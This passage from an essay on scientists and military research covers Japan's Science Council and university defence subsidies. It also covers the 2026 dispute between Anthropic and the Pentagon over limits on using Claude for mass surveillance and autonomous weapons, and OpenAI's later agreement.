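In July 2022 the council told the government that it was "unrealistic" to separate technologies that can serve military purposes from those that cannot. The Japan News' *Applications from Universities Triple for Defense Research Subsidy Program* (2025) describes this as a change of stance that in effect approved dual-use research. Vesti.ru's *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования* reports that a scholar told the South China Morning Post the new position was "more balanced". Applications from universities doubled the next year, nearly doubled again in 2024, and reached 291 in 2026.

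The timing fits, but Russia had also invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Japanese governments were raising defence spending. Applications from companies, which had no academy to reassure them, also nearly doubled, from 69 in 2023 to 134 in 2025.

The ministry had also changed its terms. Some universities had complained that the programme commissioned research, so a professor was in effect doing research for the ministry. In 2025 the ministry began offering subsidies for research that scientists carry out on their own initiative, and 29 of the 49 projects it selected that year received them. This change makes it hard to attribute the jump to 123 applications to a statement the council had made three years earlier. The rise in 2023 and 2024 is easier to connect with the statement because the new subsidies did not yet exist, but the numbers were still small.

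The Sekai Nippo columnist gives another explanation, that universities need money and a record of results. He blames the council for creating an atmosphere in which universities felt they must not accept defence funds, and he considers its decline a victory for academic freedom. The council had also appealed to academic freedom, but to argue against such funding, when it warned that the state might direct research. Each side has a point, because a professor loses some freedom if her university forbids her to apply or if her field can get money only from the army.

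In October 2020 the Japanese prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six of the 105 scholars the council had nominated as members, and would not explain why. All six worked in law, the humanities or the social sciences, and several had opposed earlier government bills on security, so the refusal was not simply a punishment for the 2017 statement. But in the dispute that followed, members of the governing party brought up the council's attitude to military research and called for the council to be separated from the state.

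In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the council from a government body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The government argued that this would make the council more independent. Many members feared it would become less independent, because the law lets the prime minister appoint the council's auditors.

The government has also stopped waiting for universities to volunteer. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* reports that in July 2026 it adopted a strategy calling for "organic links" between science and national security. It plans to set up research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030. Scientists from different institutions will work there under measures to prevent leaks, and university ethics committees may have little say over their work.

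### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough for them. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had normally used for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but the litigation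 continued.

Amodei's reason is close to ICRAC's technical case and has the same weakness: it no longer applies once the software is good enough, and it leaves open who decides when that is. The Pentagon's supporters argued, reasonably, that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights within the law. But American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy the Pentagon can rewrite, so "any lawful purpose" left the decision almost entirely to the Pentagon. A supplier that knows how often its product fails is entitled to refuse to sell it for a particular use. The customer can then buy elsewhere, but trying to drive the supplier out of the rest of the government's business is much harder to justify.

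No statement on the dispute by the ACM, the IEEE or AAAI has been found, though one may exist. But hundreds of employees at Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their managers to hold to the same two limits. In March, more than 30 people from the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a brief to the court. Like the 2015 signatories, they acted as individuals, but they were in a better position than most of that group to put pressure on an employer.

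The pressure may have affected the wording of the next contract. Hours after the deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and the principle of human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. The surveillance ban resembles Anthropic's condition. The responsibility principle is weaker, because it still allows fully autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a hundred drones over a town to find their own targets meets the requirement if he is responsible for the attack, even though no person chose the targets.
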